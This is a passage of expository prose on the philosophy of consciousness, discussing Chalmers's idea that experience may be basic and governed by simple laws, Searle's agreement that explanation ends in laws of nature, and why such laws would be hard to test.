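They could also explain some features of experience. Chalmers allows that the way the visual system processes colours might explain how colour experiences relate to one another. If the brain represents orange as closer to red than to blue, that might be why orange looks more like red. We would have to assume that colours look like something, but we could still explain why we have this experience and not another.

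The answer could also be a general law. Physicists treat mass and space-time as basic and describe how they relate to everything else, and nobody rejects a theory of matter because it doesn't explain why there is any matter. Chalmers thinks experience could be basic in the same way, with its own laws connecting it to physical processes. *How can we construct a science of consciousness?* describes finding such principles as an eventual goal of the same research that looks for neural correlates. Chalmers expects basic laws to be simple, so a long catalogue of brain areas wouldn't qualify. Searle told Harnad that how and why questions stop at the laws of nature. Both philosophers therefore expect the search to end with laws of nature, although Chalmers calls his view a kind of dualism and Searle rejects dualism.

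Such a law would be harder to test than a law of physics. Chalmers accepts that no experiment on experience can be conclusive for every observer, and that theorists will have to rely partly on simplicity and on agreement with other sciences. People's reports can at least count against a proposed law. But two laws might fit every result from human beings and still differ on whether an octopus or a chatbot is conscious, and simplicity might be the only reason to prefer one.
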